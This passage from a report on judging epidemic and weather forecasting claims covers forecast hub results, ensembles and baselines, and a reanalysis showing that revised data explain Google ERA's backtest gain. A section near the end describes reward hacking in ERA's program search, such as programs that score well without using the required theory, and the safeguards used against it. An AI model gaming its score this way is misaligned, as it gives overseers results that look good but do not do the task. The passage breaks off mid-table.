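The two-thirds figure depends on the period and models studied. An earlier draft of the same study, which covered a shorter period and a different set of models, found that only about half beat the baseline. The longer period added new waves and changed which teams had submitted often enough to qualify. Even in the final version, only four models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline at both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the pandemic's four phases.

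Whether a model beats the baseline also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. On plain average WIS, 11 models beat the baseline one week ahead and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. The baseline uses last week's count, which is a decent guess for next week but a poor one for next month, so a developer who reports only the four-week result has chosen the easier comparison. More models beat the baseline at four weeks even though the forecasts themselves were less accurate, with about 76% more error than at one week. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state had roughly three to four times the one-week error at that horizon.

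Each individual model made the best forecast for some place and week, but most did badly elsewhere. The ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half for more than 85% of its forecasts, although it ranked first less often than any other model. About 95% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals, and only one other model, UMass-MechBayes, had coverage within five percentage points of 95%.

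Both the submitted models and the ensemble tended to forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of the outcomes. The researchers chose these waves after seeing them, so the examples don't show how common the problem is. In the worst week for the ensemble's four-week forecasts, 15 of 26 other models beat it, but a health official would have needed to know beforehand which models those would be.

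Teams submitted or changed about 6% of the forecasts more than 24 hours after the deadline. They declared that they were fixing coding errors and had used no later data, and the evaluators accepted this.

### COVID-19 cases in the United States

Forecasts of cases did much worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021 for the nation, the states and more than 3,000 counties. At the state level, 7 of 22 models beat the baseline, including the hub's ensemble. At the national level, 11 did. The paper's abstract states that most case forecasts beat the baseline, but the state-level results support the discussion section, which states that few teams did.

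Nearly all teams were overconfident. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Forecasts were also generally worse for small places than for large ones, although county officials probably have more use for county forecasts than national ones.

Most models did worse against the baseline when the epidemic was rising or falling. Lopez and colleagues classified each week in each state as rising, peak, falling or low, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. During the growth of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The baseline always forecast no change, but it beat most teams in rising and falling weeks because its intervals were wider.

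Teams were most likely to forecast a rise for weeks that turned out to be peaks. By then they had noticed the wave, and they projected that it would keep growing.

In December 2021, as Omicron spread, the ensemble had its worst scores of the whole period. Reported cases fell outside its 95% interval in most places, even for forecasts made one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that month.

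Lopez and colleagues suggest that deaths were easier to forecast than cases because most people who die of COVID-19 appear in the case counts first. Teams forecasting deaths can therefore look at recent cases, but teams forecasting cases have no equally clear early signal. If a vendor has successfully forecast a quantity that lags behind others, as deaths lag behind cases, that is poor evidence that it can forecast one that leads.

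A model called LNQ-ens1 did best by most measures and was the only one whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale. Its makers combined three machine-learning models, using weights they chose by hand each week. They stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so the model's record doesn't include the Delta and Omicron waves.

### Ten seasons of influenza

In FluSight's first two seasons of forecasting hospital admissions, 5 of the 21 models that teams submitted beat the baseline in 2021-22, and 11 of 16 did in 2022-23. The published counts are 6 of 23 and 12 of 18 because they include the hub's ensemble, which beat the baseline in both seasons, and count the baseline itself in the total.

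The jump may not mean that the modellers got better. The first evaluation covered only 18 weeks and an unusually late wave, and it began less than three weeks after hospitals were required to report flu admissions. The second season had a steep early rise and a steep fall, which a flat baseline predicts poorly. The set of teams also changed, and only 13 groups qualified in both seasons.

The ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the second. Only CMU-TimeSeries, a statistical model from Carnegie Mellon University that extrapolates from patterns in past data, beat it both times. More typically, a model's performance varied between seasons, as it did for MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a mechanistic model from Northeastern University that simulates how infection spreads through a population. It did slightly worse than the baseline in 2021-22, with a relative WIS of 1.02, but came first the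 next season, with 0.61.

Flu forecasts also failed at turning points. In one week of November 2022, the ensemble's 95% intervals for one-week-ahead forecasts contained only 29% of outcomes. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the intervals contained 15% of outcomes in the worst week.

The next season's results were better. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models that qualified, and the baseline beat only nine. CDC scored that season's forecasts on the logarithmic scale, so the results aren't strictly comparable with those of the previous two seasons.

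| Target | Forecasts made | Models that beat the baseline, as published | Hub ensemble's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 deaths | April 2020 to October 2021 | 18 of 27 | 1st |
| US COVID-19 cases, states | July 2020 to December 2021 | 7 of 22 | 2nd |
| US flu admissions | February to June 2022 | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| US flu admissions | October 2022 to May 2023 | 12 of 18 | 5th |
| US flu admissions | October 2023 to May 2024 | 19 of 28 | 2nd |

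In 2024-25, some individual models scored better than the ensemble. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from the Carnegie Mellon group behind CMU-TimeSeries, gives a mean WIS of 128.6 for the best model, PSI-PROF, 139.7 for CMU-TimeSeries and 140.8 for the ensemble. A different model had the lowest error when only the central forecast was scored. Delphi calls its entry a "moving target" that changed several times.

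Hines and colleagues combined ten seasons of forecasts, six of influenza-like illness starting in 2014-15 and four of hospital admissions ending in 2024-25. No type of model consistently performed best, but the ensemble ranked among the best every season. This result is stronger than any single season could give because the ten seasons covered two targets, two scoring rules and a changing set of teams.

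### Hubs in Europe

A German-Polish project fixed both its forecasts and its evaluation in advance. It *preregistered* the evaluation, meaning that it filed the plan before it had the results. A hub's deadline stops forecasters from changing their answers, but without preregistration the evaluators can still choose the horizon, the score or the period after seeing the outcomes. Such a choice can matter a lot. In the US death forecasts, either 11 or 19 models beat the baseline, depending on the horizon.

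*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers ten weeks from October to December 2020, when the second wave began in both countries. Thirteen teams forecast cases and deaths. The evaluation focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because governments were changing their restrictions and longer forecasts depended on future changes. The ensemble did well, especially on coverage, but did not clearly beat the individual models. With only ten weeks of data from two countries, and with errors in neighbouring weeks tending to be correlated, the study could not have shown which of two similarly accurate models was better.

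The follow-up, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, covers January to April 2021 and 15 models. Many, but not all, beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead, and the ensembles did very well. Restrictions were steadier in these months, which made the task easier. The models still had trouble predicting the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant took over.

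The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub was much larger, covering 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that the hub's ensemble outperformed 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Combining the models with a median instead of a mean made more difference than any scheme tried for weighting them by past performance.

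Its successor for respiratory illness, RespiCast, collects forecasts for 26 European countries. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers the winters of 2023-24 and 2024-25. The ensemble beat the baseline and most individual models, but it was overconfident and performed less well where fewer teams took part.

### Why a plain median is hard to beat

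Hub organisers have to guess which models will be best next time, so it is hard to weight models by quality, even though giving the worst the same weight as the best seems wasteful. Weighting the flu models by their 2021-22 results would have given less weight to MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH just before the season it won.

Giving the better model more weight helps an ensemble only if the organisers can identify that model reliably enough. Suppose an ensemble averages two models whose errors are independent and centred on zero, with average squared errors of 1 and 2. Equal weights give the ensemble an average squared error of 0.75. The ideal weights, two-thirds on the better model and one-third on the other, reduce it to 0.67. If the organisers mix up the models and put two-thirds on the worse one, the error is 1. Compared with equal weights, unequal weights therefore lower the error by 0.08 if the organisers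 choose correctly and raise it by 0.25 if they don't, so they reduce the error on average only if the organisers identify the better model more than three times out of four.

The US COVID-19 hub began running a second ensemble in February 2021 that weighted models by past performance. For cases, it did no better than the plain median ensemble. For deaths, Cramer and colleagues report that more complex ensembles were modestly more accurate but less steady.

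Part of the ensemble's consistency follows from arithmetic. Suppose seven teams each forecast a single number and the outcome is higher than their median. The three forecasts below the median must then be at least as far from the outcome as the median is. If the outcome is lower than the median, the same is true of the three forecasts above it, so the median always does at least as well as half of its members. (This guarantee is weaker for a full set of quantiles, because a team can be close at one level and far off at another.) A long run of top-half finishes is therefore weak evidence of an ensemble's skill, and its low average error is much better evidence.

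The ensemble can only cancel errors that differ between models. If n models have the same average squared error, s², and any two of them have errors with correlation r, then the average of their forecasts has a squared error of

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

If the errors are independent, r is 0, and 20 models cut the typical error (the square root of this quantity) by 78%. If the correlation is 0.5, 20 models cut it by only 28%, and no number of models could cut it by more than 29%. The formula is for a mean, but the median has the same limit.

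Hub models are likely to make the same errors because they rely on the same reports, with the same delays, and few of them can predict a new variant or a change in people's behaviour. When nearly all of them forecast too little growth, the median forecast is also too low. An ensemble therefore limits the effect of one team's mistake but offers little protection against a surprise that catches every team.

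An ensemble of models is not guaranteed to rank first, or even to beat a simple rule. *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, a review of the methods, describes a West Nile virus forecasting contest in the United States in which a historical average outperformed the ensemble and most of the models.

### Weak baselines and thin ensembles

These comparisons may overstate the skill of the submitted models. A forecast of "same as last week" ignores the season, the trend and everything else known about the disease, so it may be easy to beat.

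The FluSight baseline was badly calibrated in 2022-23, when its 95% intervals contained only 74% of outcomes. In the COVID-19 data, some of the baseline's largest errors came in weeks when a state reported a backlog of old deaths all at once. The baseline used the inflated count as its forecast for the following weeks, so a team could improve its score relative to the baseline just by ignoring an obvious reporting glitch.

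The flu results from 2021-22 allow a rough comparison with a model slightly harder to beat than the baseline. One entry, CEID-Walk, was itself nearly a baseline. It was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and treats later changes as unpredictable, with a simple method of handling outliers. Its relative WIS was 0.93, and only four of the other 20 submitted models did better.

The objection that the baseline is weak has less force against the main finding, because losing to a weak baseline is stronger evidence against a model. In 2021-22, 16 of 21 flu models did worse than the baseline. Its weakness also has little effect on how the models rank, since they are all compared with the same baseline. But it inflates claims such as "40% better than the baseline", which mean little unless the reader knows how good the baseline was. For a seasonal disease, the historical average for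 the time of year is an obvious second baseline, although FluSight could hardly have used one in 2021 because the hospital data had almost no history.

A similar worry applies to claims of beating the ensemble. If only three teams forecast for a country, the ensemble there is the median of three forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the formula above gives an average of three models about 13% more error than an average of 20, a difference that even a poor model could make up.

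In the US, an average of 41 models a week forecast COVID-19 deaths in the first ten months of 2021, and the flu hub had between 10 and 21 qualifying models in every week of its first two seasons of hospital forecasts. Small ensembles are a bigger concern in parts of Europe, given RespiCast's weaker results with fewer teams. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) points out that hubs depend on volunteers with competing priorities, and that organisers have had little practical guidance on how the number of models affects the result. A claim to have beaten an ensemble should state how many models the ensemble contained.

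### Companies, universities and machine learning

Companies have taken part in these hubs from early on. Cramer and colleagues' description of the COVID-19 dataset lists employees of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Walmart and the health-data firm IQVIA among the contributors.

The evaluations classify models by method, but the names of the entries allow an informal count by employer. Of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less for COVID-19 deaths, five came from university researchers, one from the consultancy Oliver Wyman and one from Steve McConnell of the software company Construx. For cases, Microsoft's model was one of only six, including the hub's ensemble, that beat the baseline both nationally and in the states.

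Company-built flu models varied so widely in accuracy that a buyer could not have predicted how a model would perform from the fact that a company had built it. Predictive Science, a small firm in San Diego, came third in both 2021-22 and 2022-23 with PSI-DICE, and its PSI-PROF had the best WIS in 2024-25. Signature Science, another contractor, entered two models in each of the first two seasons, and neither beat the baseline in either season. The weaker model's relative WIS was 1.97 in the first season.

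Machine-learning models have a mixed record. Hines and colleagues found that statistical models generally did better than both machine-learning and mechanistic ones in the six seasons of influenza-like illness forecasts, but found no consistent difference in the four seasons of hospital admission forecasts. In 2022-23, one entry that used only machine learning, VTSanghani-ExogModel, did slightly better than the baseline, with a relative WIS of 0.98, but only 61% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals.

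The only model to beat the ensemble in 2023-24 was UMass-flusion, which averages two machine-learning models and a simpler statistical one. Because the hospital data covered only a short period, its developers also trained it on two older and longer flu records. The MIGHTE-Nsemble team, whose model came fourth in 2022-23, did something similar with records of patients' symptoms. Both results suggest that machine learning can forecast flu well when it has enough data, although neither separates the effect of the method from that of the extra data. More data did not guarantee an advantage, since three of the seven best models for COVID-19 deaths used only the standard counts of cases, hospital patients and deaths.

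The labels are loose. For 2023-24, CDC sorted models by keywords in the teams' descriptions, and the teams did some checking. "Neural" and "random forest" counted as signs of machine learning, but so did "Bayesian", which many statisticians would use for quite traditional models. One model could carry several labels. Comparing such groups can rule out a large, general advantage for machine learning, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

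### Who takes part and who leaves

Teams choose whether to join a hub and which methods to use. A group that chooses machine learning may also have more staff or better data, or be more willing to keep fixing its model, and any of these could explain its score. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of one of its component models, its data or its weekly manual adjustments. They recommend experiments that remove one feature at a time and rerun the model. A hub cannot run these experiments because it collects forecasts, not code.

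Vendors who expect to do badly can decline to take part, and teams can leave when they are losing or run out of money. The flu ensemble had 31 contributing groups in mid-March 2025 (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 19, 2025*, 2025) and 25 by late May (CDC, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of May 28, 2025*, 2025). Some of the groups that left may have lost interest as the season faded.

Minimum-participation rules exclude many of the remaining models. In 2022-23, the flu evaluators left 12 models out of the final table for submitting too few forecasts and kept 16. One of the excluded models, which relied on human judgment, was the best calibrated during the most difficult months, from October to January, when admissions climbed and then peaked. It was the only model whose 95% intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes in that period.

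Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast better, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may have improved these teams, or weaker teams may have dropped out, leaving those that were good from the start. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each team's later seasons with its first and include the teams that left.

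## Google's epidemic forecasting claims, tested retrospectively and in real time

Google has claimed high accuracy for three systems that estimate or forecast disease: Google Flu Trends in 2008, a COVID-19 model in 2020, and Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), an AI system that writes forecasting programs, in 2025. ERA is the clearest case because it has been tested both retrospectively and in real time. In the retrospective test, it beat the COVID-19 hub's ensemble by 11%, but two outside researchers traced nearly all of that gain to leakage. Google then submitted forecasts to three hubs in real time, and these also did well.

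The claims rest on different scores and periods.

| System | Claim | Score | Period | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | follows CDC's figures closely | correlation | 2007-08 | backtest |
| COVID-19 model | only the hub ensemble did better | percentage error | 2020-21 | prospective |
| ERA, one model at a time | 11% less error than the hub ensemble | WIS | winter 2024-25 | backtest |
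| ERA, 14 models | each beat the hub ensemble | WIS | three forecast dates in April 2025 | backtest |
| ERA, many models combined | matched or beat three hub ensembles | WIS on the logarithmic scale | winter 2025-26 | prospective |

### Google Flu Trends and the 2020 model

Google Flu Trends estimated the current level of influenza from Google searches. The CDC's figures on doctor visits took one to two weeks to appear, while Google could produce a nowcast within about a day. Its developers compared some 50 million search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that worked best together. The resulting estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on data from 2007-08 that the developers had set aside for testing.

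Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size. Estimates that were double the true figure every week would have a perfect correlation of 1. A high correlation also doesn't show that the system is more accurate than a simple rule, such as reusing CDC's figure from two weeks ago. Flu usually changes slowly enough for that figure to be a fair guess.

In a 2014 *Science* paper, David Lazer and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's older figures had about a third less error than Google's estimates. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the search data did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine had altered what people searched for. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

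The 2020 model was a more conventional forecasting model, which Google built with the Harvard Global Health Institute. Its first public forecasts came out in August of that year. Like many epidemic models, it represented how people move between groups such as the infected and the recovered, but it used machine learning to set the rates. Google reported that only the hub's ensemble had a lower percentage error.

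Google's researchers also published *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19 in the USA and Japan* in 2021. The national error for new deaths stayed below 8% in the United States and below 29% in Japan. For cumulative deaths, it stayed below 2% in the United States and below 10% in Japan.

The cumulative figures make the forecasts look much more accurate than they are, because most of a cumulative total is already known on the day of the forecast. If 300,000 people have died and 60,000 more die in the next four weeks, a forecast of 54,000 new deaths is 10% too low, but it misses the cumulative total by only 1.7%. The study's prospective design is a strength. However, percentage error favours forecasts that are too low, and the weighted interval score (WIS) used by hubs would have been a harder test.

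### How ERA writes a forecasting model

ERA uses a language model to write a program that predicts hospital admissions, rather than to predict them directly, and then keeps improving the program. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, applied ERA to six scientific problems, including forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions. *Nature* published the paper in May 2026.

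The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the score to be improved, and writes a Python program. ERA runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, and calculates its score. It then selects one of the programs written so far and prompts the language model to write a new version. The programs form a tree, with each new version attached to the one it came from.

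If ERA always selected the best program so far, it could get stuck, since a mediocre program may be one change away from a very good one. It therefore selects the program with the highest value of

rank + (1 ÷ number of programs) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this program).

A program's visit count is one for itself plus one for every version descended from it. The first term is larger for programs that score well, and the second is larger for programs that ERA has barely explored. Suppose there are 100 programs with 400 visits in total, and ranks run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The second term adds 0.1 for a program with one visit and 0.01 for a program with 19. ERA would choose the program with one visit even if it ranked eight places lower.

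ERA keeps every program, so it can return to an old one when a series of changes stops producing improvements. For the COVID-19 task, each search covered 2,000 programs. Users can add research ideas to the instructions, such as a short description of another team's model.

Aygün and colleagues compared this search with taking the best of many separate attempts. On a flu forecasting task, the search gave a better (lower) WIS with all five language models they tried. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score fell from 92.4 to 72.7. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell only from 85.0 to 84.6, which is within the usual variation between runs. These scores come from the validation data that ERA uses to choose between programs, so they show that the search is good at lowering the score it selects on, which isn't quite the same as forecasting well.

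### The backtest on the winter of 2024-25

Aygün and colleagues copied the COVID-19 hub's task. ERA forecast admissions in 52 states and other jurisdictions for the current week and the three after it, using the hub's 23 quantiles. For each forecasting period, it searched for the program with the best WIS over the preceding six weeks and used it to make the forecasts. This sensible precaution prevented ERA from choosing a program by its score on the weeks used to evaluate it.

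Over the season, the forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, against 29.1 for the hub's ensemble. That is the 11% improvement.

The problem was that ERA and the hub's teams used different versions of the data. The teams had worked each week from the admissions file as it stood that week, while ERA worked from the file as it stood on 1 May 2025, when hospitals had already corrected most of the winter's figures. The paper discloses this in one sentence of its methods section, which acknowledges "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". Its supplement nevertheless attributes the gain to better prediction and rejects the idea that it was a statistical artefact.

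The paper's other claim is that 14 ERA models outperformed the hub's ensemble. Ten were hybrids, in which a language model had combined the ideas of two existing models. One was ERA's version of a model that another team had submitted to the hub, and three came from Google's AI research assistants.

That comparison covers only three forecast dates, from 5 to 19 April 2025. With four horizons and 52 jurisdictions, this makes 624 forecasts, but the dates are only a week apart, so the forecasts overlap and their errors are likely to be closely related. ERA had also produced dozens of candidates, some of which could have come out ahead over three weeks by luck. The abstract gives the number 14 without mentioning the three weeks.

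Aygün and colleagues also had ERA rebuild eight models from the short descriptions their teams had given the hub. Six of the rebuilt versions scored better than the originals. The original forecasts used provisional data and the rebuilt ones used a later file, so the better scores may not mean that ERA writes better code than the teams did.

### How two researchers traced the gain to revised data

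Bracher and Funk, researchers in Karlsruhe and London, published their reanalysis in August 2026, beginning with signs of a problem in the published results. ERA's largest advantage was for the reference date of 28 December 2024, when its mean WIS was 49 and the ensemble's was 73. That date accounted for 28% of the season's gain. Hospital figures are especially unreliable over the holidays, so this was also a date when corrected data would help most.

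The second sign was that, in the charts for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly started at a different level from the admissions just before them. The teams were unlikely to ignore the latest count week after week, so they had probably seen a different count from the one in the chart.

Neither sign was conclusive, so Bracher and Funk asked Google's team for the underlying forecasts, which the team shared. They then compared the latest count available to the hub on each forecast date with the corrected count that ERA had used. In the nine cases with the largest corrections, the mean WIS was 88 for ERA and 189 for the ensemble. These nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of ERA's total gain over the ensemble.

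They next grouped all 1,430 state-weeks by the size of the correction, first as a percentage and then as a number of admissions. In each group they divided ERA's mean WIS by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

| Correction, in percent | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Correction, in admissions | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 20% | 1.00 | at most 1 | 27% | 1.01 |
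| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 5 to 10 | 13% | 0.99 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 10 to 25 | 20% | 0.91 |
| over 25% | 18% | 0.69 | over 25 | 19% | 0.81 |

ERA and the teams were equally accurate where the teams had seen practically the same figure as ERA, but ERA was 31% better where the figure later changed by more than a quarter. Corrections changed the latest count by more than 10% in about 40% of state-weeks.

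Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain. The table shows that ERA was still 8% better where the correction was only 1% to 5%, but this may not reflect genuine skill, because 5% of a large state's admissions can be a lot of people, and large states dominate an average WIS. Measured in admissions instead, the correction was at most ten in 61% of state-weeks, and ERA's overall advantage in those was 2%.

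Even the top row may overstate ERA's performance. A team in the hub couldn't know in advance which counts would later be corrected, so a careful team would have widened its intervals every week, which would have worsened its score in the weeks when no correction came. ERA's search used already corrected data, so programs that allowed for errors in the latest count would have had little advantage.

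State-weeks with small corrections may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having less disease activity, and the reanalysis can't separate the effects of these differences from leakage. A more direct test would repeat both ERA's search and its forecasts using the data as they stood each week. A simpler check would run the hub's own baseline on the corrected file. Because the baseline has no skill to improve, any gain would have to come from the data.

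Still, changes in the data very likely explain the gain. It is missing where the data hardly changed and largest where they changed most, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from a better forecasting method.

A live forecaster also has to predict how recent data will be corrected. In a German hub for respiratory diseases, every indicator was subject to later revision, so the teams combined their forecasts with an estimate of what the current figures would become. Schienle (2026), in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, reports that these estimates were convincing overall, but some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. ERA's backtest for the same winter did not include this step.

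Bracher and Funk find a tie with the ensemble impressive, though less spectacular than an 11% win, and stress that they don't doubt the method itself. Google's team disclosed that it used corrected data, but Bracher and Funk think disclosure isn't enough, because many researchers underestimate how large the effect of such data can be. They offered to link any reply from Google's team in their manuscript. The manuscript links no reply, but it does discuss a later study in which ERA had to forecast without corrected data.

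### Three hubs in real time

Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to FluSight when the 2025-26 season opened in November. Late in 2025 it also joined CDC's hubs for COVID-19 and for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe lung infections in infants and old people. According to Google Research (2026), it submitted flu forecasts for every state and all horizons, so it didn't choose only the easier ones. Because it was forecasting in real time, Google worked from the same provisional figures as the other teams.

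The main claim of *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) is that an ensemble of ERA's models "consistently matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles for all three diseases. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) are bolder in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, a post on Google's research blog, where they claim the best average accuracy of the season for each disease.

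| Disease | Google's reported position | Who did the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 1st, with the hub ensemble 7th of 39 | CDC |
| COVID-19 | at or near the top in April, best season average in May | public leaderboard run by Nicholas Reich |
| RSV | strong in April, best season average in May | Google's internal analysis in April |

The flu result has the best support. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) compared the 39 of 53 models that had submitted at least 75% of the required forecasts. On the same day, Shamsi (2026) announced in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that CDC had found Google's model the best. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more seasons in FluSight have tended to forecast better, so ERA's first place in its first flu season is notable.

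The evidence for COVID-19 and RSV is less independent. Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst whose laboratory launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. He also consulted on Google's project and co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues. The hubs archive forecasts publicly, so the forecasts cannot be changed later, but whoever runs a leaderboard still chooses the weeks, the scale and the minimum participation.

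In late April, Google Research wrote that RSV had no public leaderboard and relied on its own analysis. Less than three weeks later, Dorfman and Brenner referred to public leaderboards for all three diseases. One for RSV may have appeared in the meantime, but until someone outside the project publishes an evaluation, the RSV claim deserves less weight than the claims about the other two diseases.

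Beating the flu ensemble was also less unusual than in some earlier seasons. If Google's model came first and the ensemble seventh, five other models also beat the ensemble, whereas only one model did in 2023-24.

On 10 December, the ensemble's published range for the week ending 27 December went no higher than 26,800 admissions nationally. CDC counted more than 40,000 admissions that week, which was the peak of the season. The ensemble's intervals also missed the fall in mid-January. Google's season average doesn't show whether its model predicted either turn, because a model could rank first through small advantages in ordinary weeks. A hospital manager would want to see the December forecasts separately, together with any false alarms.

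### Keeping the search from gaming its score

A system that tries thousands of programs will find ways to improve its score that its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In backtests that changed one part of the system at a time, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking.

A search that minimizes the ordinary WIS can favor programs that forecast large states well and small states badly, because large states contribute most of the total error. Suppose a program cuts the WIS in California from 200 to 180 but doubles it from 4 to 8 in each of four small states. The total falls by 4 points, so the program scores better overall although it is worse in four of the five states. On the logarithmic scale, where errors are roughly proportional, the increases in the four small states would outweigh the improvement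 in California.

The second safeguard was an automated judge that checked each program's structure during the search. Without this check, when the instructions call for a model based on a particular theory of how disease spreads, the search might favour a program that scores well but doesn't actually use the theory. In the earlier study, people had checked by hand whether the programs followed their instructions. Such checks matter if the aim is to combine models that really differ.

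Google Research ranked the forecasts by WIS on the logarithmic scale, so the safeguard also brought the search closer to the score used in the published comparison. This is legitimate when the score is known in advance, and every other team could have done the same. A hospital planning its beds should still ask for Google's scores on the ordinary scale, where the ranking may differ.

### What the real-time result says about the backtest

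Google's success in 2025-26 doesn't show that the 11% claim was correct. The earlier version of ERA picked a single program for each period, while the version in the hubs combined several. Bracher and Funk give this difference as one reason the two results are compatible, and add that models' relative performance can change a lot from year to year. Neither test shows whether the new version would also have won in 2024-25, or whether the old one would have ranked in the middle in 2025-26.

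The hubs locked Google's forecasts but not the code that produced them, so Google's engineers could still change it. Martinson and colleagues describe the system as autonomous, and it may well have needed little help. But ERA's rank doesn't show how well it would work for a health department without those engineers.

Google also had two flu entries, FluEns and FluBoostQR, listed in Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026), so in principle it could have waited to see which did better and advertised that one. This seems a minor concern because CDC already listed FluEns as a contributing model in December 2025, and CDC's forecast file for 30 May 2026 still included it (CDC, 2026).

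A larger concern is that these results cover only one winter, and flu models' rankings have changed sharply between seasons before. Good results for three diseases are better evidence than a good result for one, but the three tests weren't independent, because all the forecasts relied on hospital reports from the same months, with the same holiday delays.

The 2026-27 season has begun, and CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) of 30 November showed flu activity still rising nationally. CDC published its evaluation of the previous season at the end of September, so an official ranking for this one may be most of a year away. Another high finish would be much stronger evidence for ERA if Google also recorded which parts of the system it had changed since the spring.

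## Prospective tests in weather and earthquake forecasting

Google DeepMind's hurricane model showed large gains on past storms, and real-time forecasts in 2025 and 2026 have largely confirmed those gains for storm tracks. In California, some earthquake models improved on the best available forecast when their makers tested them on past data, but over the next ten years none did significantly better than that forecast. Hurricane forecasters score every model on the same storms. Seismologists go further by having a testing centre run the modellers' code.

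### How the hurricane center compares models

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, the center compares its forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm from all the evidence. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best track, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). The intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots.

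As in epidemic hubs, a model that skips a few difficult cases can have a misleadingly good average score. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, therefore publish only "homogeneous" comparisons, which score every model on the same set of forecasts. DeepMind's model wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison leaves those storms out for every model. To be included, a model also has to be available at least two-thirds of the time, because one that is often missing would shrink the sample for all the others.

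The center also accounts for model forecasts that arrive late. Its forecasters publish their 12:00 forecast at 15:00, but the 12:00 run of GFS, the main American weather model, isn't ready until about 16:00, so the evaluators use the 06:00 run and shift it to match the storm's observed position at 12:00. It is easy to overlook this delay in a backtest and credit a model with forecasts that arrived too late to use.

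The baseline for tracks, CLIPER5, uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms. Skill is the percentage improvement on it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error.

For the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's average error at 48 hours was 190.6 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 53.4, which gave the official forecast a skill of 72%.

A similar baseline for wind speed shows how hard the 2025 Atlantic season was to forecast. The baseline's error was 90% higher than in the previous five years, while the error of the official five-day intensity forecasts was only 50% higher, so the forecasters' skill rose from 32% to 46%.

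### DeepMind's first season

Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (June 2025) reported that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model predicted five-day tracks that were on average 140 km closer to the truth than those of the leading physics-based ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). DeepMind also reported lower intensity errors than HAFS, a detailed American hurricane model. This was a backtest, but it followed the NHC's rule of comparing models on the same set of forecasts.

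The NHC's forecasters then received the model's predictions live. The tables give the errors from Cangialosi and colleagues' report. They compare the model's track errors with those of ECMWF's single physics-based forecast, and its intensity errors with those of one version of HAFS.

Average track error in 2025, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: ECMWF | E. Pacific: official | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: ECMWF |
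|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
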